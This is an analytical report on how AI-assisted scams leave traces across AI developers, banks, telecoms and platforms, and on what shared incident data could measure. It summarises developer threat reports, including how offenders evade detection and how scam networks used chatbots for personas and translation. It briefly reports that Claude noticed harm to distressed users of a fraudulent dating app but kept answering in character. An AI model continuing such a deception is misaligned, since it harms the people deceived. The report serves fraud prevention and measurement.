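# Sharing misuse incident data between AI developers, banks, telecoms and platforms

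## How a scam made with AI leaves traces at several companies

Misuse incident data are records of real events in which a person used an artificial intelligence (AI) system to defraud or otherwise abuse someone, or tried to. A linked series of such events counts as one incident. The data exclude faults of the system itself, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad advice when nobody intended harm. AI developers, social media and messaging platforms, telecom operators, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges each hold a different part of the data about these incidents. They might share those parts to stop fraud that is under way or to measure how much AI contributes to fraud. The two purposes need different data, so an arrangement that works well for stopping fraud may yield almost nothing for measurement.

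Scams usually pass through several companies' systems. *Understanding Scam Trends and Rail Paths from Reddit Self-Disclosure Narratives* (Zhang, Bottarelli and colleagues, 2026) examined accounts of scams posted on Reddit between 2023 and 2025. The researchers used a language model to mark the sequence of channels in 1,800 posts and sort the channels into four kinds: identity (a hijacked email account, for example), communication, platform and payment. In 85.7% of the posts the scam involved more than one kind, and investment scams involved the most, with an average of 2.7. These figures may not hold for scams in general, because the researchers aimed for equal numbers of posts per scam type and chose posts from which a reader could reconstruct a chain of events. In 26.2% of cases the first channel was unknown, for example because the poster found an account taken over and could not tell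 how.

Companies also find it hard to tell which of their data would help another industry. In April and May 2022, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense and security think tank, and the industry group Stop Scams UK held three workshops for specialists from banks, technology companies and telecom providers. *Enabling Cross-Sector Data-Sharing to Better Prevent and Detect Scams* (Westmore, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports that asking firms what data they had or wanted produced little useful information. Firms struggled to grasp the extent of their own data and knew even less about anyone else's. The participants instead traced particular scams step by step, asking where each company could have intervened and with what data.

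### An invented investment scam

The following case is fictional, including its dates and sums, but its elements are typical of real scams. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes real networks that, between them, used chatbot-written personas, advertisements, bulk text messages, chat groups and fictitious trading platforms. The sequence follows the usual course of cryptocurrency investment fraud in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes the complaints that the public files with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to this kind of fraud in 2025, more than to any other kind.

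On day 1 an offender opens an account with a commercial chatbot and has it write a life story for "Daniel Marsh", an investment adviser who does not exist, and a month of social media posts in his voice. On day 10 the offender buys an advertisement on a social platform for Marsh's free trading course. A woman of 61 fills in the form and leaves her phone number. Two days later she receives a text message over a telecom network, from a number that the offender will discard within the week. It contains a link to an investors' group on a messaging app, which she joins on day 13. Over the next three weeks the offender chats with her daily as Marsh, pasting her messages into the chatbot and copying the replies back.

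On day 35 she makes her first bank transfer, of $500, to what she believes is Marsh's brokerage. The money goes to a mule account, a bank account that receives stolen money and passes it on. Its holder may be an accomplice, or someone who answered a job advertisement and only partly understands the arrangement. Within the hour the holder forwards the money to an exchange, buys cryptocurrency there and sends it to a wallet (an address that holds cryptocurrency) outside the exchange. A fake trading site shows the woman a rising balance, and she pays four more times, the last on day 100, for a total of $24,000. On day 150 she tries to withdraw her gains, and "Marsh" asks for a tax payment first. On day 155 she calls her bank.

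By then some of the companies have already acted. The social platform took the advertisement down on day 20, after users complained that it promised guaranteed returns. The messaging app closed the group on day 60, when another member reported it, and passed Marsh's name and the group's details to the AI developer. The developer found the matching account and banned it on day 90. None of them knew that the woman was paying, and she made her last transfer ten days after the ban.

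| Company | What its record contains | When it learns of the fraud | What it never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Account details; prompts and replies, including the victim's pasted messages | 3 months after the first prompt, through the messaging app | Whether anyone paid, and how much |
| Social platform | Advertiser's account, the advertisement, the completed forms | 10 days after the advertisement, as a suspicion only | Who wrote the text; what happened to people who answered |
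| Telecom operator | Sending and receiving numbers, time of the message | Never | That the message belonged to a scam |
| Messaging app | Phone numbers, group name, membership, any messages a user attaches to a report | 7 weeks after the group opened | Payments; losses of members who did not report |
| Victim's bank | Payee's account, amounts, times, the victim's later statement | 4 months after the first transfer, from the victim | Who ran the scam; whether AI wrote the messages |
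| Mule's bank | Account holder's identity, money in and out | 4 months after the first transfer, from the victim's bank | How the offender persuaded the victim |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Customer's identity, purchases, destination wallet | 5 months after the first purchase, from the police | Who controls the wallet; what the victim believed she was buying |

A delay of four months is plausible for the bank, because it depends on the victim to notice the scam. In 2025 the FBI used complaint data to find and warn 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know that they were being scammed. That share is probably higher than it would be in a random sample of victims, because the operation tries to reach people before they pay more. Whitworth's *I had £20,000 stolen*, a story for the BBC radio program *Money Box*, describes an investor who took 17 months to discover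 the fraud. Victims of romance scams make ten payments on average before they or their bank realize, according to the *APP Fraud report 2025*, from a group of British parliamentarians. Evidence also disappears during the delay. If the telecom operator in the invented case deletes its message logs after three months, the log of the text message no longer exists when the woman calls her bank.

Even a company that investigates a scam thoroughly cannot see all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case that also began with a lead from a messaging app. OpenAI did not establish the total losses and could not verify those that the scammers mentioned in their chats. Cryptocurrency records can show losses, but not the conversations that led to them. The researchers Griffin and Mei used clusters of wallets to estimate that "pig butchering", a long-running scam in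 which offenders cultivate a victim before taking the money, cost victims $75 billion between 2020 and 2024. *Victim as a Service* (2025), a study of how to engage scammers in conversation, objects that such indirect measures give no insight into lures and tactics, or into how these change.

Small changes to the invented case would alter or remove rows of the table. *Scams where you’ve been tricked into making a payment*, guidance from Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with financial firms, describes a variant in which the victim first pays into a cryptocurrency account in her own name and sends the currency on from there. The scheme then needs no mule account, and her bank has only the record of a customer moving her own money. The offender might also spread the writing over several chatbots, so that no developer holds all the prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting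 malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Or the offender might use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The prompts would then stay on the offender's own machine, and the model's developer could not see how it was used.

### Signals and incident records

A signal is a piece of data that points to an offender, such as a phone number, web address, account number or device identifier. Companies use it to block the offender now. An incident record is a structured account of one incident, covering what the offender did, with which tools, to whom and with what loss. Companies use it to learn what happened. In the invented case, the mule's account number is a signal, while the incident record would cover events from the first prompt to the call on day 155.

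NIST (2017), the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in computer security. It defines indicators as observable traces suggesting that an attack is imminent, under way or complete, and lists them separately from descriptions of an attacker's behavior. Neither is quite an incident record. A description of behavior, for example, can cover many attacks without giving the loss in any of them.

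A shared account number can help stop a fraudulent transfer even when nobody knows who wrote the scam emails or whether a chatbot helped. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri received an email with false instructions to wire more than $1.3 million, and the FBI asked banks to freeze the receiving account. The account holder was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April a city office in Oregon reported a fraudulent transfer of more than $6 million. FBI staff searched their earlier cases and found the same account number. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the wire and the sending bank could recall it.

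Signals lose their value quickly. OpenAI found that scam operations very often restart after a ban with some details changed. Legal protection for acting on a signal can also be brief. Under Australia's scams law, a company that disrupts a suspected scam has safe harbor (conditional protection from liability) for at most 28 days after the intelligence becomes actionable, according to the law firm Corrs' guide *The new Scams Prevention Framework*. That limit restrains blocking on suspicion and doesn't measure how long an offender keeps a phone number, but it suits data meant for immediate use.

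Companies that exchange signals do not build up a collection of incident records, however many of them join. A bank that circulates the mule's account number has no reason to attach the advertisement, the conversation or the victim's losses, because other banks can block the account without them, and each added detail takes time and may expose a customer. When a second bank then stops a payment to that account, it does not find out how much the offender would have taken or how the offender reached its customer. Signals also leave out anything that nobody flagged. The woman never reported the text message, so the number behind it would not appear on any list, although the scam depended on it.

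Signals such as phone numbers and web domains are more informative when they come with incident records. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) linked scam reports that shared a phone number, email address, web domain or IP address (a device's address on the internet). Each cluster of linked reports may be the work of one group. The paper also searched the reports' written descriptions, which a list of phone numbers would not include, and found that scams impersonating the US tax authority rose sharply between January and April 2025 and peaked around the filing deadline.

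The workshop participants in Westmore and colleagues also distinguished data on a fraud that has happened from signs that one may be about to happen. They generally thought sharing data on a completed fraud was easier to justify. This distinction is different from the one between signals and incident records, since a phone number taken from a proven fraud is still a signal, not an incident record.

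### What each purpose requires

To stop current fraud, companies need signals within hours or minutes. They can tolerate gaps and some errors because a bank, for example, can hold a suspicious payment and release it once the customer has explained it. Two kinds of organization already share data mainly for this purpose. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a member organization through which firms in one industry exchange threat information. A fraud consortium is a group of firms, mostly financial, that pool records of confirmed or suspected fraud.

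Measuring AI's part in fraud would take something closer to a shared incident corpus, a collection of incident records from several industries that is open to approved users. The records would need ground truth, meaning confirmed facts for checking an estimate or a test. In the invented case, those facts include the $24,000 loss, the link between the advertisement and the transfers, and the fact that the chatbot wrote Marsh's messages. The victim's bank can confirm the loss and the AI developer can confirm that the chatbot wrote the messages, but neither company's files connect the two unless the offender happened to paste the account number or some other shared detail into a prompt.

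Such facts are useful partly for checking safety evaluations, which test, usually before release, whether an AI model can or will help with harm. A tester might ask a model to invent an adviser like Marsh and then grade how convincing he is. Testers cannot tell from the grade alone whether models with high grades go on to cause more fraud, because the fraud would happen after release.

Confirmed facts about AI-assisted scams would still not be enough to measure uplift, which is how much more harm an offender can do with an AI model than with the other tools available. Suppose that a gang takes $100,000 a month using a chatbot and would have taken $80,000 using stock scripts and an ordinary translation service. The gang used AI to take the full $100,000, but the uplift is $20,000. A corpus of only AI-assisted scams would include the $100,000 but provide no way to work out the $20,000. It would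 also need comparable scams that offenders ran without AI, and preferably failed attempts as well. Even that comparison could mislead, since the gangs that adopt AI first may already be more capable.

Delays also matter less for measurement than for stopping payments. A full record of the invented case, completed six months after the first transfer, would come too late to freeze any money but would be almost as useful for measurement. A bank needs only the mule's account number to stop a payment, while a researcher would use that number mainly to link one company's record to another's.

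## What AI developers see in their own accounts

When a developer runs its AI model as an online service, it normally keeps what each customer types and what the model replies. In the invented case, the developer therefore held much of the conversation between "Daniel Marsh" and the victim, but did not look at it until a messaging app passed on a name. Real investigations can start the same way, and some end in a threat report, a company's published account of misuse it found and stopped on its own service. Threat reports are the best public evidence of what offenders ask chatbots to do, but they give little idea of how often offenders ask or how much money offenders take as a result.

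### From a flag to a threat report

Much of the checking is automatic. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are versions of its Claude models that it has prompted or trained to detect one type of violation each. Several can run at once during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), and users can also report content. Google also runs classifiers on its Gemini models, builds protections into the models and disables malicious accounts.

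Fraud is hard to flag because many of the requests involved are harmless in themselves. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Its investigators therefore look for patterns in how a group of users behaves rather than judging each exchange in isolation.

Information from another company, or from the offenders themselves, can supply the missing context. In 2025 a network that probably operated from Cambodia sent bulk text messages to US phone numbers, including that of an OpenAI investigator. The investigator then received the network's WhatsApp messages, so OpenAI could compare what the operators had asked ChatGPT to write with what a target would see.

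When investigators find one suspicious account, they look for others that the same people control. In one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a surveillance operation in which shared infrastructure led the company to a second group of accounts. Such links can mislead because unrelated people sometimes share an account. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

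The developer then bans the accounts it has linked, and the offenders often try to return or go elsewhere. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), the company's principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, described a political influence operation that stopped posting on social media for about ten weeks after OpenAI banned it, then resumed with text from another source. Months later, Anthropic announced that it had caught and banned the same operation. Nimmo did not know where it went after that.

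Developers also pass signals to other companies and to the authorities. OpenAI and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, exchanged information about scammers that helped with further bans. Some developers belong to groups where firms share knowledge of threats, such as the Frontier Model Forum for AI companies and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which OpenAI and Microsoft have joined. If developers publish anything about an incident, they do so last, often months after it happened.

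### OpenAI's reports on scam networks

In October 2025 OpenAI described scam networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that it had banned over the previous three months. Most of their requests were for simple tasks like translation. All the scam operations the company had banned that year used its models mainly to work faster or on a larger scale, and most of the activity involved adding AI to existing schemes.

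Fake investment firms run from Cambodia and Nigeria used ChatGPT to write and translate correspondence and to produce content for their websites. A scam center in Myanmar also used it for office work, including staff schedules, desk and dormitory assignments and bookkeeping. Some of its operators asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. A Nigerian operation asked for advice on reaching wealthy people in Latin America through social media advertisements, and had the model check its proposed advertisements against a platform's published terms.

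The text message OpenAI's investigator received led to a WhatsApp group in which about six accounts discussed investments. One posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying confidence. The operators had written the whole conversation in Chinese and translated it in a single block. When WhatsApp closed their groups, they used ChatGPT to write messages blaming a competitor for false reports.

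These findings show which tasks offenders gave to the model, but not how much it helped them. Translation, for example, is a simple task, but a gang whose staff do not speak the victims' language may depend on it, so AI could help even an old scheme a great deal.

OpenAI also estimates in its October report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as offenders use it to commit them. It has published no method for this estimate. It says people ask ChatGPT about possible scams millions of times a month, and Nimmo said at the OpenAI event that the company was looking at the scale of prompts, not at who sent them. The estimate may therefore compare prompts rather than people, in which case an operator who translates 200 messages would count as much as 200 people who each check one.

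Scam checks are also easier to count than uses for scams, because someone who asks whether a text message is a scam states the purpose openly, while an offender's translation request looks like anyone else's. If OpenAI missed some of the fraud, the true ratio is lower than its estimate. Even as it stands, the estimate implies a lot of misuse. If people checked two million messages a month, for example, a ratio of at most three would mean at least about 670,000 uses for scams.

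The ratio also does not show that the chatbot prevents more fraud than it assists. Nimmo acknowledged that scammers do not generally target young people who are good with technology, and these may be most of the people who think of asking a chatbot. The checks could still be useful as data. For every scam operation in the October report, OpenAI found that ChatGPT had also helped people recognize the scam. Its logs therefore include some messages that targets received, as well as messages that offenders wrote.

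OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a more automated scheme. A network that very likely operated from Cambodia advertised a dating service to Indonesian men on social media, using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators then took over on the messaging app Telegram and pressed the men to pay for a series of "tasks". The operators had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim with a "kill" value, which was the operators' estimate of how much they could take in a final payment.

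Those daily reports resemble incident records, but the offenders supplied the figures. OpenAI inferred that the network might be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but could not verify either claim. Its report also describes the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", which is stronger than its evidence supports because a target is not necessarily a victim.

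In a second case in the February report, scammers posed as lawyers and as the FBI's complaint center to charge fraud victims for recovering their lost money. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public alerts, so there is outside confirmation that the scam took place, but OpenAI still could not confirm what victims had lost.

### The Poipet case

On July 31, 2026, OpenAI published the case that began with a lead from WhatsApp earlier that year. OpenAI concluded that the accounts very likely originated in Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet, a city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. The network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams and often combined them. Some operators used dating personas to win targets' trust, then proposed investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as police and demanded fines for serious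 crimes that the targets had supposedly committed.

The operators used ChatGPT to create personas and to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram. They also generated images of forged documents, including passports, legal notices and confirmations of stock purchases. They told targets to pay activation fees, the invented fines or deposits to unlock rewards, and then send screenshots of the transfers or account information as proof. Such a screenshot could connect a developer's record to a bank's, but OpenAI does not report that operators uploaded any to ChatGPT.

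Other requests suggested human trafficking. Some users made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, housing, meals and visas. They kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances. Some of the people typing the prompts may have been working under duress, so an incident record that lists every account holder as an offender could be wrong.

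Judging by the scammers' own messages, the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets. The messages also mentioned unverified losses of thousands of dollars for individual victims. These claims could be too high if workers exaggerated their takings to please a supervisor, or too low if some of the business never passed through ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared signals with industry partners and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return.

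### Reports from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a fraud in which a Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as many of the people on them, although it advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The personas produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users spent in-app coins to keep chatting.

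The studio also paid real people to join the apps, roughly one for every three AI personas. These workers made the video calls that Claude could not. A small model from another company suggested replies for them to send, and a third model produced profile pictures.

The fraud would have been hard to recognize from any one of these conversations. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and they did not mention the deception or the charges in a way that someone reading a single exchange could see. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but still answered in character. Anthropic probably understood the scheme as well as it did because the studio had also used Claude to build the apps. Even so, its account does not estimate how much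 users paid. The 25,000 people are the targets who chatted with a persona, and only some of them may have spent money.

A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) described a store for stolen payment cards, a romance scam bot, a service for making synthetic identities and an offender who used stolen data to profile victims. The romance bot ran on Telegram and wrote dating messages for other scammers. Anthropic considers the dating apps a much larger operation of a similar kind, not a new technique.

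Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* covers phishing, cryptocurrency fraud, malicious finance apps and police impersonation that the company's analysts see across its products, but it gives no count of scams that used Gemini. Its section on "AI cryptocurrency investments" describes fake token giveaways and tutorials that trick people into running harmful code, but does not say whether the offenders used AI to make them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on data from Gemini and investigations at hacked companies, but is mainly about cyberattacks. Because Google runs a chatbot as well as email, advertising and app-store services, it might be able to follow a scam from the prompt to the advertisement using only its own data, though the advisory reports no such case.

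The largest figure comes from Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025), which reports that the company stopped $4 billion in fraud attempts in the year to April 2025. According to a note on method, this total covers all fraud and scam attempts against Microsoft and its customers, although much of the issue is about AI-generated shops, reviews and job advertisements. Microsoft observed no use of AI in some of the attempts. In 2024, for example, a criminal group phoned people while posing as IT support and persuaded them to give it remote access to their computers. Microsoft (2026) called AI a "force multiplier" for malicious activity in the summary of its annual security report, but again did not count the frauds that used it.

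| Report | Figures relevant to fraud | What the figures cover | Victims' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | ChatGPT identifies scams up to 3 times as often as it serves them | All use of ChatGPT; no published method | None given |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Hundreds of targets at a time | One network, from the scammers' own inputs | Thousands of dollars a day, unverified |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hundreds of targets | One network, from the scammers' own messages | Thousands of dollars for some victims, unverified |
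| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people, 2.36 million messages | One operation over two weeks | None given |
| Google, scams advisory | None on misuse of Gemini | Trends across Google's products | Estimates from other organizations, for fraud in general |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | $4 billion in attempts stopped | All fraud attempts, with or without AI | None given |

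### Which cases reach a threat report

Developers choose which cases to publish, and their criteria can change. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) quotes that spring's threat report, in which Anthropic called its examples "representative of broader patterns". In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. Both statements may be accurate, but comparing the two reports is a poor way to judge whether fraud has become more automated, because the first presents supposedly typical cases and the second exceptional ones. The same caution applies to comparing OpenAI's October 2025 cases involving translators with Anthropic's cases involving dating apps.

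A developer can choose only from the cases it finds, and careful offenders are probably harder to find. In its discussion of biological research, Anthropic remarks that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated users, while others hide their purpose behind a plausible one. The same is likely true of fraud. Some customers also have zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their prompts. Anthropic found one platform using such a service to hide what its users were doing.

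When offenders run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer has no record of what they do with it. Anthropic's report describes a consultant who used Claude to help build a phone-monitoring system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant interrupted the design work but did not affect the system. Threat reports don't show how many fraud gangs also run models locally. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it is "only one part of the world of AI".

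The reports also lack a total against which to compare the published cases. OpenAI says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. That number includes hacking and political influence operations as well as scams. It would grow if OpenAI hired more investigators or decided to publish more, even if offenders did nothing new.

Ban totals do not fill the gap. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but not how many of the bans were for fraud. The total can include people who broke other rules, such as by using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. About 398,000 users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or roughly one in ten of those appealed. The error rate for all bans could be different, because more than 96% were not appealed.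 Some of those account owners may have deserved the ban, and others may have opened a new account instead of appealing.

Threat reports can therefore establish, at most, that offenders have used AI in a particular way at least once. The evidence for this is often good, since the developer has the prompts. But the reports can't show how common the practice is or whether it works better than what offenders did before. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI calls its evidence too fragmentary for reliable comparisons between scams. It also judges that the choice of distribution method, such as targeted advertisements, plays a significant part in a scam's success regardless of how much AI the operation uses. Anthropic says that it tries to measure uplift by looking at the speed, scale and depth of an operation. For the dating apps, it could count the messages but had no similar studio working without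 AI for comparison.

### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have reason to keep some of their evidence private because offenders read threat reports and news about detection. Nimmo recalled at the OpenAI event that for a few months around the end of 2023, investigators could find fake social media accounts by searching for "as an AI language model". The phrase then became a popular joke, and the method stopped working. Later, after much online discussion of long dashes as a sign of AI writing, scammers in Cambodia told ChatGPT not to use them.

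Secrecy makes offenders harder for others to recognize, so Nimmo also argued for exposing them as much as possible. In his experience, people who hide one sign tend to create another. For instance, operators who delete the dashes by hand may leave garbled sentences.

In the dating app case, Anthropic published web domains, a network address and the names of several apps, but it shared some details only with Apple and Google. These were the identities under which the studio had published in the app stores and how it had evaded their reviews. The two companies could act on this information, while publishing the evasion methods might have helped other studios copy them. Developers also have to protect victims. When OpenAI reproduced one of the Indonesian network's daily reports, which identified each victim, it blacked out parts of the text.

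These reasons apply much less to totals than to detection methods and personal details. Developers already publish totals for another kind of abuse. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the same period. An offender would learn almost nothing about how to avoid a ban from a half-yearly count of accounts banned for fraud. The count would miss undetected fraud, but it would show how small a share of the known cases developers have published.

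## What banks, telecoms and platforms record, and what reaches public counts

Banks, telecom operators and platforms hold far more records of fraud than developers publish, and some of those records include who lost money and how much. They rarely show whether the offender used AI. Several official counts still use an AI label, which can depend on what a victim wrote in a complaint or which box a company ticked on a form.

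### Bank case files and British fraud figures

A bank's fraud case file contains the payment records and the customer's description of events, and the bank relies on that description for everything that happened before the payment. In the invented case, the woman could show her bank the chat with "Daniel Marsh", but the bank could not tell from it that a chatbot had written his replies.

US banks must also report many suspected crimes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. These suspicious activity reports include a written narrative, which can mention AI. In November 2024 FinCEN asked banks to add a specific keyword when they suspected a deepfake, a realistic imitation of a person's face or voice made with AI. The keyword helps investigators search the reports, but it covers only the deepfakes banks notice, and the reports are confidential.

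In Britain, banks and card companies send fraud totals to their trade body, UK Finance, which publishes them in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* puts the 2025 total at more than four million cases. UK Finance counts each affected card or account as one case, so someone who loses money from three cards counts three times. Authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which an offender tricks the victim into making a transfer, accounted for about 6% of the cases but roughly 45% of the losses (248,070 cases and £576.4 million).

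The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counts APP fraud differently because it monitors whether firms refund victims. Customers made about 438,300 claims in the 18 months to March 2026, of which 301,500 fell under the refund rules. Firms repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost, which implies losses of about £359 million. That is well below UK Finance's figure for 2025 alone, probably because the regulator's loss figure leaves out claims that the refund rules do not cover.

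UK Finance's report has chapters on how victims paid and on what enabled the fraud, but none on AI. Tennant attributes much of the growth in fraud to criminals' use of AI, but doesn't say how many cases involved it. Losses to investment scams rose by 40% in a year. AI may have contributed, but the increase alone is weak evidence of that, since losses would also rise if offenders bought more advertisements or hired more staff.

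### Phone records and platform takedowns

A telecom operator typically records the two numbers, the time and the duration of each call, but not the conversation. A call with a cloned voice therefore leaves the same kind of record as a call from a person reading a script.

Telecom data are more useful for tracing the route of a call. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, describes work with an industry group and other authorities to trace illegal calls from abroad to the internet phone companies that had let them into the US network. The FTC sent those companies more than 30 warning letters. Such a trace identifies a company that carried the call, but that company may know little about the caller.

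Complaints to the FTC include some of what phone records omit. In 2025, people who told the FTC how a scammer first reached them most often named a text message. Scams that began on social media caused the largest losses, more than $2 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Telecom operators may therefore see more of the attempts, and social platforms more of the scams that cause large losses.

Platforms store the advertisements and profiles themselves, so they have more to examine than banks or telecom operators. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025. This number, like OpenAI's count of disrupted networks, can grow simply because the company finds more, and it does not measure how many people saw an advertisement or paid.

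Of the 159 million scam advertisements Meta removed, it took down 92% before anyone reported them. This percentage covers only advertisements that Meta removed, so it is not a detection rate, and it would be the same if Meta had missed another 159 million. It implies that users were first to report about 13 million of the removed advertisements. Those reports may be more useful for an incident record because a user can describe what happened after seeing the advertisement.

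Meta also removed 10.9 million accounts that it associated with scam centers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. One worker can run many accounts, so the number of offenders is probably much lower. It is also unclear how many removals were mistakes. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That content amounted to hundreds of billions of items, so even a rate of 0.05% could mean 100 million wrong removals. The rate for scam advertisements could be much higher or lower.

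The takedown figures do not separate scams made with AI from other scams. Meta does count advertisements for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people, and removed more than 344,000 of these advertisements between November 2025 and January 2026. Meta can count them because AI is the product on sale, so a reviewer can recognize it from the advertisement. An advertisement for Marsh's trading course would look much the same whether a person or AI wrote it.

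### Who decides that a case involved AI

The FBI publishes the most detailed official count of AI in fraud. Its complaint center received 22,364 "AI Related" complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. The label covers any complaint that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". FBI analysts review complaints and apply such labels, but they rely largely on what the victim wrote.

The count can therefore miss scams that used AI and include scams that didn't. In the invented case, the woman's complaint would probably not count, although a chatbot wrote most of Marsh's messages. If Marsh had written everything himself and sold her a nonexistent "AI trading system", her complaint would count.

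The share of complaints with the label varies a lot by type of crime:

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints | AI-related losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | 0.9% |
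| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise, in which an offender typically poses as an executive or a supplier to redirect a company's payment, has the lowest share in the table. Yet the FBI's first example of AI in fraud is chatbots writing official-sounding emails that appear to come from a company's chief executive. The share may be low only because victims see no sign of AI in a well-written email. Investment fraud may have the highest share partly because scammers advertise AI trading products, or because victims later recognize a celebrity endorsement as fake. The shares for individual crimes may be somewhat too low, because the FBI's breakdown by crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints.

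The FBI compares total investment fraud losses of more than $8 billion with the $632 million in the AI-related complaints, and concludes that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers did not use AI.

The bureau did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend yet. Future figures could also be misleading, because the count could fall while offenders use more AI. Suppose people file 100,000 complaints in a year. Offenders use AI in 30,000 of them, and one victim in ten notices. Of the other 70,000 victims, 1% mention AI for some other reason. The count is 3,000 + 700 = 3,700. A year later, offenders use AI in 60,000 of 100,000 cases, but the fakes have improved and only one victim in twenty notices. The count is now 3,000 + 400 = 3,400, which is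 8% lower, although the use of AI has doubled. Some of the signs the FBI describes, such as lip movements that do not match the sound in a video interview, are flaws that may disappear as models improve.

The label also changed meaning as others repeated it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* describes the $893 million as losses to "AI-enabled fraud", a narrower category than complaints that refer to AI. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online scams and crimes are each about seven times the FBI's figures, so it seems to have applied a single multiplier. A multiplier can correct for victims who never complained,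 but not for AI that victims failed to notice or for complaints that mention AI when the offender did not use it.

The FTC has a larger database but no comparable figure. It received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. The reports come from consumers and from nearly 180 other sources, including the FBI's complaint center, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice. The fraud trends that the FTC presented to Congress in March 2026 do not include a count of AI cases. For imposter scams, where a cloned voice might be especially useful, the FTC breaks down losses by whom the scammer impersonated (nearly $1 billion for businesses and about $920 million for government agencies), not by the tools the scammer used.

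Earlier data on FTC complaints have the same ambiguity as the FBI's label. In March 2024 PYMNTS, a payments news site, relayed a Bloomberg report based on a public records request. The FTC had received two complaints about advertisements that mentioned AI in February 2023, and 14 a year later. The counts covered both advertisements that used AI and advertisements that only claimed to.

US agencies have no common definition of a scam. In April 2025, GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that agencies develop one, along with a government-wide estimate of losses. The FBI disagreed with the recommendations on both. Agreeing on a definition of an AI-assisted scam would be harder, because it would also require deciding whether using AI to translate one message is enough.

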